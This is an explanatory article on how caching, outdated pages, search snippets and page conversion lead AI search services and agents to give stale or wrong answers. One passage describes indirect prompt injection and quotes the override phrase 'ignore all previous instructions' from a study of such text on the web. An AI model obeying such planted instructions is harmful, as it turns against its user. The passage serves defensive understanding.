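# Benign web artifacts that mislead AI systems without any attacker

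## What a benign web artifact is and how a page reaches a model

AI systems now read web pages to answer questions and carry out tasks for people, and ordinary features of those pages sometimes mislead them. For April Fools' Day in 2020, the journalist Ben Black published a spoof story on Cwmbran Life, a community news site in Wales, saying that Guinness World Records had recognised the town of Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. Black marked the story as a prank that afternoon, but found the next day that a larger news website had copied it without permission, and the copy stayed online. Five years later, Google's AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results, presented the record as real, qualified only by "reportedly". The BBC article *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'* includes a screenshot that shows a learner-driver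 website's version of the story just below the summary, so Google may have got the story from any of several copies.

The roundabout story is a benign web artifact, which is a feature of web content that misleads an AI system even though nobody put it there to influence one. "Benign" describes the intent behind the feature, and the consequences can still be serious. An attacker, by contrast, adds or changes content to make an AI system err or act against its user.

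Two kinds of AI system encounter these artifacts. An AI search service, such as ChatGPT search or Google's AI Overviews, searches the web, reads pages and writes an answer. A web agent clicks, types and navigates on websites itself. Both rely on a language model, which produces text from the text (and often images) it receives. The model receives web pages only through other software, which finds, copies and reshapes them and can lose a good deal of their content in the process.

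### The path from page to answer

A crawler copies pages in bulk on its own schedule, while a live fetch requests a single page because a user has just asked something. OpenAI runs separate programs for these jobs. OAI-SearchBot gathers pages for ChatGPT's search, and ChatGPT-User visits a page when a user's question requires it. A third program, GPTBot, collects text for training future models.

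Some content is lost at this first step. Many sites insert their main text with JavaScript, code that a browser runs after the page arrives, so a fetcher that does not run the code misses that text. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) planted unguessable codes on test pages and asked the search services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to report them. The services returned every code in ordinary page text but none that appeared only after a script ran. This loss depends on the service; Google tells website owners that its search systems can process JavaScript. A site may also send a fetcher a different version of the page than a reader would get, depending on region, language or the site's rules for bots.

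Many services then keep a stored copy of the page, which they reuse instead of fetching the page again. Google's *URL context* documentation describes a tool that lets Gemini models read pages at addresses a user supplies. The tool looks in Google's index first and fetches the live page only if the index has no copy. Google warns that some of the information may be stale, meaning no longer true or current. The copy lacks any changes the publisher has made since it was stored, including corrections, and it usually carries no sign of its age. Anthropic's programming interface gives developers a retrieval time, but Chen and colleagues found no service that showed one to the person reading the answer.

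The next step is retrieval, which selects the pages the model will read. Google calls the overall method retrieval-augmented generation. Its ordinary ranking systems pick relevant pages from the index, and the model writes its response from those pages rather than from memory alone. The model also generates extra searches, which Google calls query fan-out. Someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds may trigger searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". These searches find more pages, including some that match a question the user never asked. Ranking can also drop the original of a story while keeping its reprints, or include pages that rank well because of their wording but say little that helps answer the question.

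A model often first receives a page as a snippet, the short extract shown in a list of search results. It may use the snippets to choose which page to open, or answer without opening any. A snippet is too short to include a qualification that appears two paragraphs later. It may come with a date, but the date can mislead. Anthropic's *Web search tool* returns each result's address, title, content and "page age", which Anthropic defines as when the site was last updated. A recently updated site can still contain a sentence that nobody has revised in ten years.

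If the system opens the page, software usually converts it from HTML, the markup that browsers read, into plainer text. *AICC* (2025), which describes a large body of web text for training models, gives a toy example of a page with the heading "Hello world!" and an advertisement in a side element. The converted page contains only the heading, as intended. But the same rules can remove things a reader needs. The page reader in *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a research agent, deletes menus, footers, sidebars, links and images, then prunes fragments of fewer than ten words. This is meant to save space and cut noise, and it probably works well for most pages. But it would also delete "By Ann Lee, 1 April 2020", which has six words, or "This article is satire", which has four, if either stood alone. Looser rules let through boilerplate, which is text repeated across a site's pages that is not the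 page's own content, such as cookie notices and legal disclaimers.

Conversion can also lose meaning carried by appearance. If a converter ignores strikethrough, a crossed-out old price reads like a current one. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026), a paper on converting office documents for AI agents, points out that benchmarks for these tools score text accuracy, reading order, tables and formulas. They mostly don't measure character formatting, so a converter can score well and still lose it.

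Researchers disagree about how much HTML itself is responsible for this. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) argues that HTML has no native layer for provenance, meaning where a piece of text came from and through whom it passed, and proposes a new format with one. The paper also reports the contrary view of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, that HTML already has enough structure for agents. The test pages of Chen and colleagues suggest that a new format would not be enough, because a provenance label helps only if the software that later processes the page keeps it. Publishers can already state author and date in JSON-LD, a machine-readable block inside the page, and about 40% of the popular homepages the team checked contained such a block. None of the three services returned codes placed in one, most likely because their converters discard everything inside script tags.

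Google describes browser agents that work from screenshots, the DOM (the browser's internal tree of page elements), and the accessibility tree (a simplified version built for screen readers). A screenshot preserves layout, so a crossed-out price still looks crossed out, but it also includes any pop-up covering part of the page.

The text finally goes into the model's context, the material it processes as it writes. Anthropic's basic search tool puts every result into the context, and Anthropic says that much of this material can be irrelevant. In later versions, the model writes code to filter the results first. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* cuts off pages that exceed a limit set by the developer, and xAI's service used only the first half megabyte of long test pages. The context also holds the user's request and the developer's instructions, alongside text from several websites. Khodayari,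 Acharya and colleagues (2026) observe in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that many applications have no reliable way to keep instructions separate from data within the context. An article is no more reliably separated from the menus and other elements around it on the page.

Then the model writes an answer or takes an action. An answer reduces a page to a sentence and a link, and few people follow the link. Chen and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time. As a result, a reader who would have recognised the roundabout story as a joke may never see the original page.

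### The route through training data

A page can also influence a model during training, before anyone asks it a question. Developers train language models on huge collections of web text. The model learns patterns and facts from a page but doesn't keep the page itself, and it mostly loses the address and date. If the publisher later corrects the page, the correction doesn't change a model already trained on the old version, though a search may bring the new version into the context.

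Converting web pages to text also affects what reaches a model. C4, an early and widely used collection, kept only lines that ended in terminal punctuation. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) notes that this rule discards every heading, since headings do not end in full stops. The rule also discards most bylines, datelines and one-word labels such as "Satire". The builders of the later FineWeb collection left their extraction software on its default plain-text setting, and the developers of Meta's Llama 3 removed Markdown, a light notation for headings and lists, because they found that it harmed performance. The paper attributes the loss of structure to the tools and the pursuit of larger quantities of text, rather than to any intent to remove it. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) similarly reports that the makers of the Nemotron-CC collection preferred one extractor to another because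 it produced more usable text. The trend has partly reversed, as newer collections draw on PDF files through models that preserve headings and layout.

### Whom the text was meant to influence

People create most benign artifacts without thinking about machine readers. They write a joke for neighbours, let a help page go out of date, or launch a site with placeholder text still in it.

Other content is meant to influence people or software other than AI systems. Advertisers try to persuade shoppers, and some site owners use keyword stuffing to manipulate search engines. Google's spam policies define keyword stuffing as filling a page with keywords or numbers in an attempt to manipulate rankings, for instance with blocks of city names. If a language model then mistakes the stuffed page for a relevant one, that is a side effect. Such content is benign in the sense used here, even when its author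 was dishonest.

Text written to influence an AI system is not a benign web artifact. The main example is indirect prompt injection, in which someone writes text in a page or document for the AI system reading it to obey as an instruction. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two further sources for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions". One common version continued with a request for a string of random numbers. Some people wrote these prompts to defend their own sites, and roughly 4,000 of the prompts were meant to protect content from AI use. These don't count either, because the people who wrote them meant to steer a model, whether or not they wished its user any harm.

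The reason for drawing the line there is practical. A person who targets an AI system can watch what it does and rewrite the text until it works, and leaves an instruction or a concealed message for a defender to look for. The owner of an outdated help page does neither. A filter for hidden commands will find nothing on a page whose only fault is last year's price. Wording alone does not settle which side of the line a page falls on, however. Of the 31,206 matches that Khodayari and colleagues checked, they rejected slightly more than half, and the recurring false alarms included tutorials, documentation and source code that merely contained the phrases. (Usage in the field varies: *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, has a category of "unintentional" prompt injection for harm without an adversary.)

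The hard cases are pages that their owners have optimised for AI answers, a practice called answer engine optimisation or generative engine optimisation. Google recommends clear headings and up-to-date facts, which help both human readers and AI systems. It also tells site owners that they don't need to rewrite anything specially for AI, and it treats mass-producing page variants to manipulate AI responses as spam. According to Search Engine Land, Google's general definition of spam used to cover only attempts to deceive users or to manipulate search systems into ranking content highly. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google added attempts to manipulate AI responses to the definition on 15 May 2026.

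The definition above excludes a page that someone altered to sway AI answers, even if every word on it is true, and includes a page made clearer for its readers. Applying it to a real page often means guessing why the page was written that way. The page's age helps a little. A block of city names from 2012 cannot have been meant for an AI search service, but the same block on a page from 2026 might be meant for both ordinary search engines and AI search services, and its author may not have distinguished between them. Any count of benign keyword stuffing on recent pages will therefore include some that was meant to sway AI answers.

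### Four kinds of error

The simplest error is a false belief, meaning only that the system treats something untrue as true. People can then act on it. In March 2026 Amazon attributed one incident on its shopping site to an engineer who had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The extent of AI's role is disputed. Amazon blames systems that let a user's mistake spread too far, while Fortune (2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document had first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents.

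A system can also mistake accurate but irrelevant text for relevant text. For example, the words in a site's menu may all be true but have no bearing on the question.

The characteristic error of web agents is a wrong action, such as clicking an advert or filling in a form for the wrong item. A wasted click counts as a wrong action even if nothing unsafe follows. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies the dangerous cases, in which an agent takes an unsafe action against the user's intent because of benign features of an instruction or its surroundings. Its experiments varied the wording of the user's instruction, so they provide only indirect evidence about web pages.

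The remaining error is that the model never sees some of the content, which is the hardest error for a user to notice. Sometimes the user is told, as when OpenAI's fetcher downloaded test files in Markdown and three other formats and the answer then reported an unsupported content type. But xAI's service dropped the end of long pages without telling the user, and an answer based on half a document looks much like one based on the whole. Missing a label or correction can also lead the model to a false belief, so one artifact may cause more than one kind of error.

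| Artifact | Where it does harm | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Old stored copy | Storing | False belief; correction never seen |
| Outdated page or snippet | Ranking, snippet | False belief |
| Reprint (a near-duplicate, repeating almost all of another text's wording) | Ranking, context, training | False belief, with too much confidence |
| Keyword stuffing | Ranking, context | Irrelevant material taken as relevant |
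| Unlabelled joke, misread byline, shared name | Conversion, answer | False belief |
| Boilerplate and template text (slots filled in a fixed pattern, or placeholders never replaced) | Conversion, context, training | Irrelevant material taken as relevant |
| Pop-up, advert or chat message | Screenshot or page tree | Wrong action |
| Script-only text, very long page | Fetching, conversion, context | Content never seen |

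## AI search services that answer from stored copies of pages

Keeping a copy of a page is cheaper and faster than fetching it for every question. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) reports that searching, downloading pages and generating an answer usually takes more than three seconds in total, and each search adds to the bill. Anthropic gives similar reasons for caching pages (storing them for reuse) in its fetch tool, and Google says its index-first tool balances speed, cost and current content. Websites also benefit, because one download can serve many readers. Chen and colleagues cite figures from Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, showing that fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than fifteenfold over 2025.

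Some customers want stored copies for privacy. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a mode in which ChatGPT searches only pages that OpenAI has already indexed or cached, so queries are less likely to reach an outside search provider. OpenAI says that the results may be older than the live page, that it does not guarantee a refresh schedule for any particular address, and that it cannot always show when it cached a page. Some regulated workspaces have this mode on by default, and the interface may not label it.

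*Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026), a post on the blog of the Japanese technology company Classmethod, describes wrong answers that may have come from a stale copy. The writer asked Claude about the limits of a new table feature in Slack. Claude answered 101 rows and 10,000 characters, and linked to the right page of Slack's documentation. The page listed 201 rows and 20,000 characters, the same figures ChatGPT had given. The writer switched Claude models and asked again several times, but kept getting the lower figures. They concluded that the fetch tool's stored copy was the most likely cause. This is plausible but unproven, because the chat app doesn't show when the page was fetched.

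### The web's rules for stored copies

Caches are much older than AI search. A browser keeps copies for one person, while a shared cache, often run by a network or hosting company, serves the same copy to many people. Publishers control both through Cache-Control, a setting in the header, which is information a server sends ahead of the page. The value "max-age=600" permits reuse for 600 seconds. "No-store" forbids keeping a copy, and "private" lets the reader's browser keep one but not a shared cache. Despite its name, "no-cache" permits storage, but the cache must check with the site before every reuse.

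That check is called revalidation. The cache sends a conditional request, under which the server sends the page only if it has changed since a given date or no longer matches a given version tag. If nothing has changed, the server returns the code 304 without the page, and the cache reuses its copy, so the reader gets current text without another full download.

An AI search service acts as a shared cache when it answers one user's question with a page it fetched for another user, but its vendor can choose whether to follow the rules for shared caches.

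### How Chen and colleagues separated fresh pages from old ones

Chen and colleagues ran their tests between 15 September and 10 November 2026 on two of their own web servers. One sat behind Cloudflare with caching switched off, and the other was connected directly to the internet so they could check that Cloudflare wasn't causing the results. Whenever they asked a service for one of the unguessable codes on a test page, the server logged every request it received.

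The team then asked a second question to check whether the service had stored the page. If the first question asked for code A, the second asked for code B from the same page. If the service answered correctly and the log showed no new request, it must have stored the page, since its earlier answer didn't contain code B. To test for staleness, the team changed the page and its codes between the two questions, so an answer with an old code must have come from the old version.

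Most of these tests used the vendors' developer APIs, with GPT-5 mini for OpenAI, Grok 4.3 for xAI and Claude Sonnet 5 for Anthropic. Google's tool behaved too erratically on the test servers to be tested the same way. With one Gemini model, it downloaded the whole page and then reported an error. The controlled results therefore cover the other three vendors, and Google appears mainly in the checks on public sites.

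### How long the old page survives

To test whether publishers' instructions affected reuse, the team served pages under 19 header settings and asked about each page again at intervals that doubled from 2.5 to 80 minutes. OpenAI's service reused every page for about 30 minutes and then fetched it again, regardless of the header, even though some headers permitted reuse for an hour. xAI's service never fetched a page again during the test, even when the header was "no-store". Anthropic's did the same until mid-October. From 17 October it fetched "no-store" pages again for every question, but still reused pages marked "private" or "no-cache". This change suggests that vendors can follow at least some of the existing rules. None of the three services sent a conditional request.

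Through their APIs, all three vendors also reused stored pages across different accounts and models in every completed trial. If Claude's chat app works the same way, the Classmethod writer could not have avoided a stale copy by changing models. Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat shared pages between two separate logins every time. Grok did so in two of three runs, Gemini reused pages only within one login, and DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again each time. The team also checked whether a page personalised through a link could leak from one API account to another, and found no leaks.

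OpenAI's service began giving updated answers about 30 minutes after a page changed, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated answers for a day or more. The team also tested whether frequent questions about a page make a service keep its old copy longer, as they would if each use restarted the storage period. OpenAI's service downloaded the page again after 36–43 minutes and xAI's after 32–33 hours, whether or not anyone had asked about it in between. The team left Anthropic out of this experiment because its service kept every HTML copy for more than three days.

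OpenAI's half-hour is less reassuring because, in about 60% of follow-up questions, its service fetched the new version of the page but still answered from the old one. Anthropic's never did this, and xAI's did so in only 2% of one set of trials. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's tool answers from the copy it already holds, while the fetch refreshes that copy for the next question, which may come from someone else. The outdated answers used about a third fewer input tokens (the units of text that a model reads and a vendor bills for) and took less time, as if the model had read no new page. The server also received exactly one fetch per question, about three seconds in, whichever version the answer contained. The team calls this explanation a guess because OpenAI hides the tool's internal steps.

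### A correction made at noon

Suppose a clinic's website gives the wrong emergency number. At 11:55 somebody asks each service about the page, and each service except Google's stores a copy. The clinic corrects the number at noon. Three more people then ask each service, at 12:20, at 15:00 and at 9:00 the next morning. The measured behaviour suggests these answers:

| Service | 12:20 | 15:00 | 9:00 next day |
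|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Old number | Fetches the page, but more likely than not gives the old number | Probably the new number |
| xAI | Old number | Old number | Old number, until about 8 pm |
| Anthropic | Old number | Old number | Old number, perhaps for days |
| Google | Probably the new number | Probably the new number | Probably the new number |

At 12:20 OpenAI's copy is 25 minutes old, so the service doesn't contact the clinic's site. By 15:00 the copy has expired and the service downloads the corrected page, but the 60% result applies. By the next morning, even a service that answers first and refreshes afterwards should have the corrected version from the previous afternoon. The Google row is based on the public counters described below because the team could not run the correction test on Google's tool.

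If nobody had asked about the page at 11:55 and the services held no earlier copy, they would have fetched the corrected page for the first question after noon, and every answer would have been right. A "no-store" header would probably have protected Anthropic's users as well, at least since mid-October. The table is also based on the assumption that consumer apps keep copies as long as the APIs do, but the app tests followed a page for only about 14 minutes.

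### Checks on public sites

Because vendors might treat an established website differently from a new test domain, Chen and colleagues also chose eight public addresses that return a number that only rises, such as the length of a blockchain or the newest item number on the forum Hacker News. If a service reports a number at four o'clock that was current at two, its answer is two hours old. The team asked each service for each number every 45 minutes for about three days and logged the true values every five minutes. On most of the counters, Google's typical lag was close to zero, OpenAI's was about one hour, xAI's about eight and Anthropic's about eleven. The cache headers made no visible difference.

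These lags fit the test-server results reasonably well. A copy that a service replaces once a day will be about twelve hours old, on average, when somebody asks. However, the lags suggest shorter lifetimes than the 32 hours for xAI and three days for Anthropic that the team measured on its own HTML pages. The counters return bare data instead of HTML, which might explain the difference, but nobody has tested that.

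The outliers were much worse. The US standards agency NIST runs a "beacon" that publishes a new random value every minute under a "no-store" header. In most rounds, Anthropic's service answered from a copy it had made on 24 October, more than ten days earlier, although it fetched "no-store" pages afresh from the team's own servers. Google's service did well when its fetch succeeded, but after a failed fetch it gave an outdated value, typically more than a day old, when admitting the failure would have been more useful.

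The team then tried 90 busy homepages whose text changed often. Anthropic's API reports when it fetched each page, and 65% of its answers came from copies more than an hour old, with 7% from copies more than a week old. Where the publisher had set a time limit on reuse, 76% of answers came from copies older than that limit. Typically 64–69% of the text in a copy less than an hour old still appeared on the live page, compared with 45–48% for copies between an hour and a week old.

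The other vendors supplied no fetch times, so the team inferred staleness from the answers. It sent each service two questions at the same moment, both asking for the words after a fixed line on the page. The test question used the page's normal address, for which the service might have stored a copy. The control question added a random tag to the address, which forces a fresh fetch. The team counted a test answer as stale if it didn't match the live page but the control answer did. Staleness can't explain the reverse result, a "control miss", so these misses show how often a service misquotes a page for other reasons.

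Anthropic had 20 stale answers against 3 control misses, a difference that chance would very rarely produce (p = 0.0005). xAI had 12 against 4, which suggests staleness but doesn't establish it. The results for Google (17 against 13) and OpenAI (10 against 9) were inconclusive. The stale label was also inaccurate. A check against Anthropic's own fetch times showed that about a quarter of the answers it marked as stale were not (76% precision) and that it missed half of the stale ones (50% recall). OpenAI's near-tie is therefore weak evidence that its answers were fresh, and the counters are the better measure.

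Citations didn't reliably show whether a service had read the page. xAI's service cited the page in nearly every answer, including the 46% in which it said it could not read the page.

### Pages that stay broken after repair

Services store errors as well as pages. In another test, the server returned an error throughout the first question. The team then repaired the page and asked again after a delay. Anthropic's service never requested the repaired page during the test, which ran for about eleven hours, and its answers kept describing the page as broken. OpenAI's service sent no request for about 25 minutes. After that it fetched the repaired page, but in 70% of those trials the answer still quoted the original error. xAI's service picked up the repair promptly if the error had been 503 (temporarily unavailable) or 403 (access refused), but after a 404 (not found) it sent no new request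 during the test.

When a server reported an internal error, OpenAI's fetcher sent three to eight requests, so it could still get the page if the fault was short. Anthropic's sent only one. If someone asks Claude about a site during a few seconds of downtime, Claude could therefore keep treating the site as broken for eleven hours or longer. The site's owner would have trouble finding out, because a service that answers from a stored failure leaves nothing in the server's log.

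### Content that no fresh copy would contain

A service can also miss a correction because it never reads the part of the page that contains it. All three services missed text that a page adds through JavaScript, and Anthropic tells developers that its fetch tool does not support such pages. When the script was in a separate file, none of the services requested it, not even xAI's, whose fetcher identifies itself to websites as an ordinary Safari or Chrome browser. All three services will therefore probably miss correction notices that a publisher displays through a script.

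OpenAI's service downloaded Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files but then rejected them. To find out why, the team served the same 2 KB of text under five different Content-Type labels, which tell software what kind of file to expect. The service read the text when it was labelled HTML or plain text and rejected it when it was labelled Markdown, XML or CSV. On public sites, it rejected 98% of XML files but read 95% of plain-text ones. Google's tool rejected every file labelled "application/xml" but read most of those labelled "text/xml", the only one of the two labels that Google lists as supported. A site owner could make a file readable or unreadable to these services by changing one line of server settings.

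Long pages are a problem mainly for xAI's service, which has a half-megabyte limit. The typical homepage in the study was 158 KB, so the limit probably doesn't affect most homepages. The pages at risk are long reports, statutes and reference lists. Anthropic's service read 2 MB pages to the end but used about 760,000 input tokens per page, which shows why a vendor might set a limit. OpenAI's service also found every code and used far fewer tokens.

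### How much a stale copy matters

Most pages don't change in a day, and many changes are trivial. Mansoor and colleagues measured how quickly the pages behind different kinds of question change by downloading them again after 1 hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and 7 days. They reported half-lives, meaning the time after which a page has a 50% chance of having changed. The half-life was 22 days for pages on history and definitions, 16 days for company facts and policies, 15 hours for news and finance, and 3 hours for live scores and prices.

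If *h* is the half-life, the chance that a page has changed after a time *t* is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*). With the eleven-hour lag of Anthropic's service on the counters, the chance that the live page has changed is about 1% for history, 40% for news and 92% for live prices. With OpenAI's one-hour lag, the figures for news and prices fall to about 5% and 21%. However, when Mansoor and colleagues had a small language model judge 396 changes, it judged that only 34% affected whether the answer was correct. If that share holds for news, an eleven-hour-old copy would give a wrong answer to roughly one news question in seven. This estimate is rough because the share probably varies by subject and a small model is an imperfect judge.

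### What testing from outside can't settle

Chen and colleagues could see only the requests that reached their servers and the answers that the services returned. They could measure how long a service kept a copy, but not whether it deleted the copy on a timer or because it ran short of space. They also can't say how often real users receive stored copies, since that depends on how many people ask about the same page, which only the vendors know. Their questions always included a page's address, whereas most people let the service choose its sources. The results also describe the services only at the time of testing, and Anthropic changed its policy midway through the study.

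The team spent about $400 on the tests and used a small model for OpenAI, although OpenAI's guide *Web search* recommends GPT-6 Astra for new projects. The storage times probably don't depend on the model, because the fetching software stores the copies and different models shared them. A stronger model might make fewer misquotations, however. It might also improve on the 60% figure, because the outdated answers involved fewer search calls, and a model that opens the page a second time might get the refreshed copy.

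### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to show the reader how old the copy is. An app could use the retrieval times from Anthropic's API to print "from a copy made on 24 October" beside the link. Anyone asking for a value that changes every minute would then have had reason to doubt the answer. Readers would still have to open the page to find out whether it had changed since that date.

Vendors also offer some control over freshness, though mostly to developers. In newer versions of its fetch tool, Anthropic provides a setting called "use_cache", which is on by default. Switching it off forces a fresh fetch. Anthropic recommends this only for fast-changing sources or when the user has asked for fresh content, because it is slower. The Classmethod writer found no equivalent in the chat app. OpenAI has a setting that restricts search to cached and indexed pages, and its default is live access.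 But Chen and colleagues got half-hour-old pages from OpenAI's service without asking for cached ones, so "live" seems to allow some reuse. (They reached OpenAI through an intermediary, OpenRouter, which may not pass on every setting.)

Revalidation is a limited fix, even though the web has had it for decades. When Mansoor and colleagues sent conditional requests to live websites, only 11.3% of the servers replied with a 304, and the average request took more than half a second. Their system, FreshCache, instead estimates the chance that a stored item is out of date from its age, its subject and how often its website changes, and reuses the item only if that chance is low enough. In a simulation with day-old copies, it avoided 97% of searches, and only 0.1% of the reused items depended on a page that had changed. A simpler cache with a fixed time limit for each kind of question avoided 72%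 of searches with an error rate of 14.9%. No vendor is known to use FreshCache, but the simulation suggests that a service could keep most of the savings without serving day-old prices.

Until vendors do something similar, a user who suspects a stale answer can use the test method as a workaround, adding an extra query item such as "?x=1" to the end of the page's address and asking again. All three services treated such an address as a new page and fetched it. This works if the website ignores the extra item, as most do. The item needs an unusual name, because Anthropic's fetcher ignores common tracking tags such as "utm_source" and would return the same old copy.

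## Outdated pages and search snippets

In August 2026, researchers at Imperial College London asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model with web search, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, limited to PayPal's main website, and opened none of the 18 results. It replied that the claim was accurate and cited the company's site. But PayPal had announced on 3 February that Enrique Lores would succeed Chriss from 1 March (PayPal, 2026). Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, report that Luna had cited an outdated article.

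Companies rarely revise old news, so this article would probably have been just as misleading if Luna had fetched it fresh, unlike a service's stored copy. PayPal published the announcement about Lores on a separate newsroom domain, so Luna's narrow search may have excluded the page it needed.

### How often models answer from snippets

Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that changed after the models' training data ended, such as athletes' clubs, quarterly revenues, deaths and drug-label wording. Each fact has an outdated value and a current one, so the team could tell stale answers from other mistakes. They first tested Luna with OpenAI's live search. Then they gave Luna and six configurations of open-weight models the same frozen list of ten search results for each of 223 facts, and made sure every list included a page with the right answer. Every prompt stated the date.

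With live search, Luna searched every time but answered 53.6% of the prompts from snippets alone. That share fell to 9.9% with the frozen results, so the search tool affects how much a model reads. Across all seven configurations, the share ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%. Reading fewer pages didn't obviously hurt Luna, which got 93.5% of plain questions right with live search and 91.8% with the frozen results.

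Other studies have also found that agents rely heavily on snippets. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), snippets took up 66–85% of the agents' context, while opened pages took up only 2–16%. In *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026), Zhou, Gao and colleagues tested agents on 320 Chinese questions about frequently updated information. The best models got about 46% right, and in 20% of the failures the agent had relied on snippets without visiting the page.

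Stale answers were more common when models read only search snippets than when they opened a page. Across the seven configurations, 6.4% of snippet-only answers were stale (87 of 1,366), compared with 1.7% when the model opened a page without citing it and 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened (8 of 632).

The gap was much larger for sports. Among the open-weight models, 20.2% of snippet-only sports answers were stale, against 2.1% of those that cited an opened page, although the second figure is one answer out of 48. Without the sports answers, the overall gap shrinks to roughly 3.1% against 1.2%. For 70% of the sports facts, at least one snippet contained the athlete's old club, and for 72% at least one contained the new club. A model that stopped at the snippets therefore often had to choose between two clubs, which may explain the gap. For drug labels, no snippet contained the outdated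 value.

These rates don't prove that skipping pages causes stale answers, because the models chose for themselves when to read. The model that opened the fewest pages, qwen3-8b, was also the least accurate on plain questions, so part of the gap may reflect which models skip reading. The team got closer to a causal test with 50 claims that named an athlete's former club as the current one. They gave three models no evidence, the usual search results, or the athlete's current Wikipedia page directly in the prompt, and counted how often each model accepted the false claim:

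| Model | No evidence | Search results | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

All 14 of gemma-4-31b's errors with search results came from runs in which it opened no page. However, putting the page in the prompt both supplies the right text and removes the snippets that contain the old club.

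The failure rates for Luna may understate the problem in ordinary use. Most prompts required a fixed final line that allowed the model to reply that it could not verify the claim. In a separate check without search, adding that line lowered Luna's rate of accepting false claims by 17.5 percentage points. But Luna is the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and larger models may fail less often.

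### An outdated page or an outdated memory

A model can give an outdated answer because it read an outdated page or because it learned a fact in training that has since changed. The user sees the same wrong answer either way. Both causes were probably present in the PayPal case, since most of Luna's training data would have named Chriss as chief executive.

Asking the model the same question without search can help show whether an outdated page caused an error. If the model answers correctly from memory but incorrectly after reading the page, the page is the cause. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested this with 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as medical advice that health authorities later withdrew. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without any document. When they added one outdated document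 and no instruction to trust it, a Qwen model from 2024 answered 37% of these questions incorrectly, and a Llama model from the same year 30%. Telling the models to follow the document raised the rates to 75% and 66%. A newer model, GPT-5.5, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after receiving an outdated document. The documents were once accurate, and Ahmed and colleagues note that the failure can occur without a malicious author.

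Outdated memory can mislead a model that has no page to read. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, questioned 67 models about the change and found that at least 20 had learned of it. When asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding a date after the reform to the question raised this rate to as much as 100% for some models. So the models had learned both the old and new provinces, and used the old ones unless the question pointed to the new ones.

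A model's prior knowledge also affects how it handles conflicting pages. When Phan and Nguyen supplied old and new passages together, small models without prior knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time. Five models with that knowledge did so 0–5% of the time, though they also differed from the small models in size or developer.

The facts in the study by Walters and colleagues had all changed after training, so the models' memories and the old pages usually pointed to the same wrong answer. Two of their results still help to separate the causes. The first is the no-evidence column in the table. Gemma-4-31b accepted half of the false claims with nothing to read, which points to memory, and search results reduced its errors. Qwen3-8b accepted only one false claim without evidence but 16 with search results, so the results seem to have introduced most of its errors. (It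 may also have known the old clubs and simply declined to confirm them.)

On questions that asked for a source, the team checked 33 citations that models had attached to stale answers, and 27 led to a page that contradicted the answer. Those answers must have come from memory or another search result. At most six could have resembled the PayPal case, in which the cited page was out of date. But the frozen search results always included a page with the right answer, which probably made contradictory citations more common than they would be on the open web.

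### What the layers of the model show

Walters and colleagues also examined the internal states of three open-weight models. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can convert the state at each layer into scores for the possible next words. The team did this with two methods, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. Each prompt contained a statement that a player was still at his old club and a question about his current club. A second version added the player's current Wikipedia page. The team compared the two versions to measure how much the page raised the new club's score and lowered the old club's.

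One prompt was about Anthony Gordon, who had moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. The page raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96 near the last layer of qwen3-8b, which answered Barcelona. Gpt-oss-20b answered Newcastle to the same prompt.

In the failures, the page raised the new club's score less than in the successes, and lowered the old club's score much less. For gemma-4-31b, the old club's score fell by an average of 21.19 in the successes and 0.48 in the failures. In failed runs of qwen3-8b, the new club typically ranked above the old one in some of the later layers, until the old club overtook it near the end. So the page affected the model's internal predictions even when it didn't change the final answer.

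This evidence is correlational because the team measured the scores without altering them, so it doesn't show whether the old club's persistence causes the wrong answer. That persistence may not come from memory alone, because the prompt also named the old club. The method matched the model's own answer in only about 85% of cases.

Ahmed and colleagues intervened inside two larger models to study how a model decides whether a document still applies. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the current date, so that a document was valid in one and outdated in the other, and swapped the internal state at the position of that date. This moved the models strongly towards the other prompt's answer, while swapping the state at the document's own date had almost no effect.

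### Failures after the right page turns up

In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on 144 harder questions, most of which required several steps of reasoning about facts that change quickly. The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 48.6% correctly without search. Its score rose to 70.1% with OpenAI's search but fell to 36.1% with DuckDuckGo.

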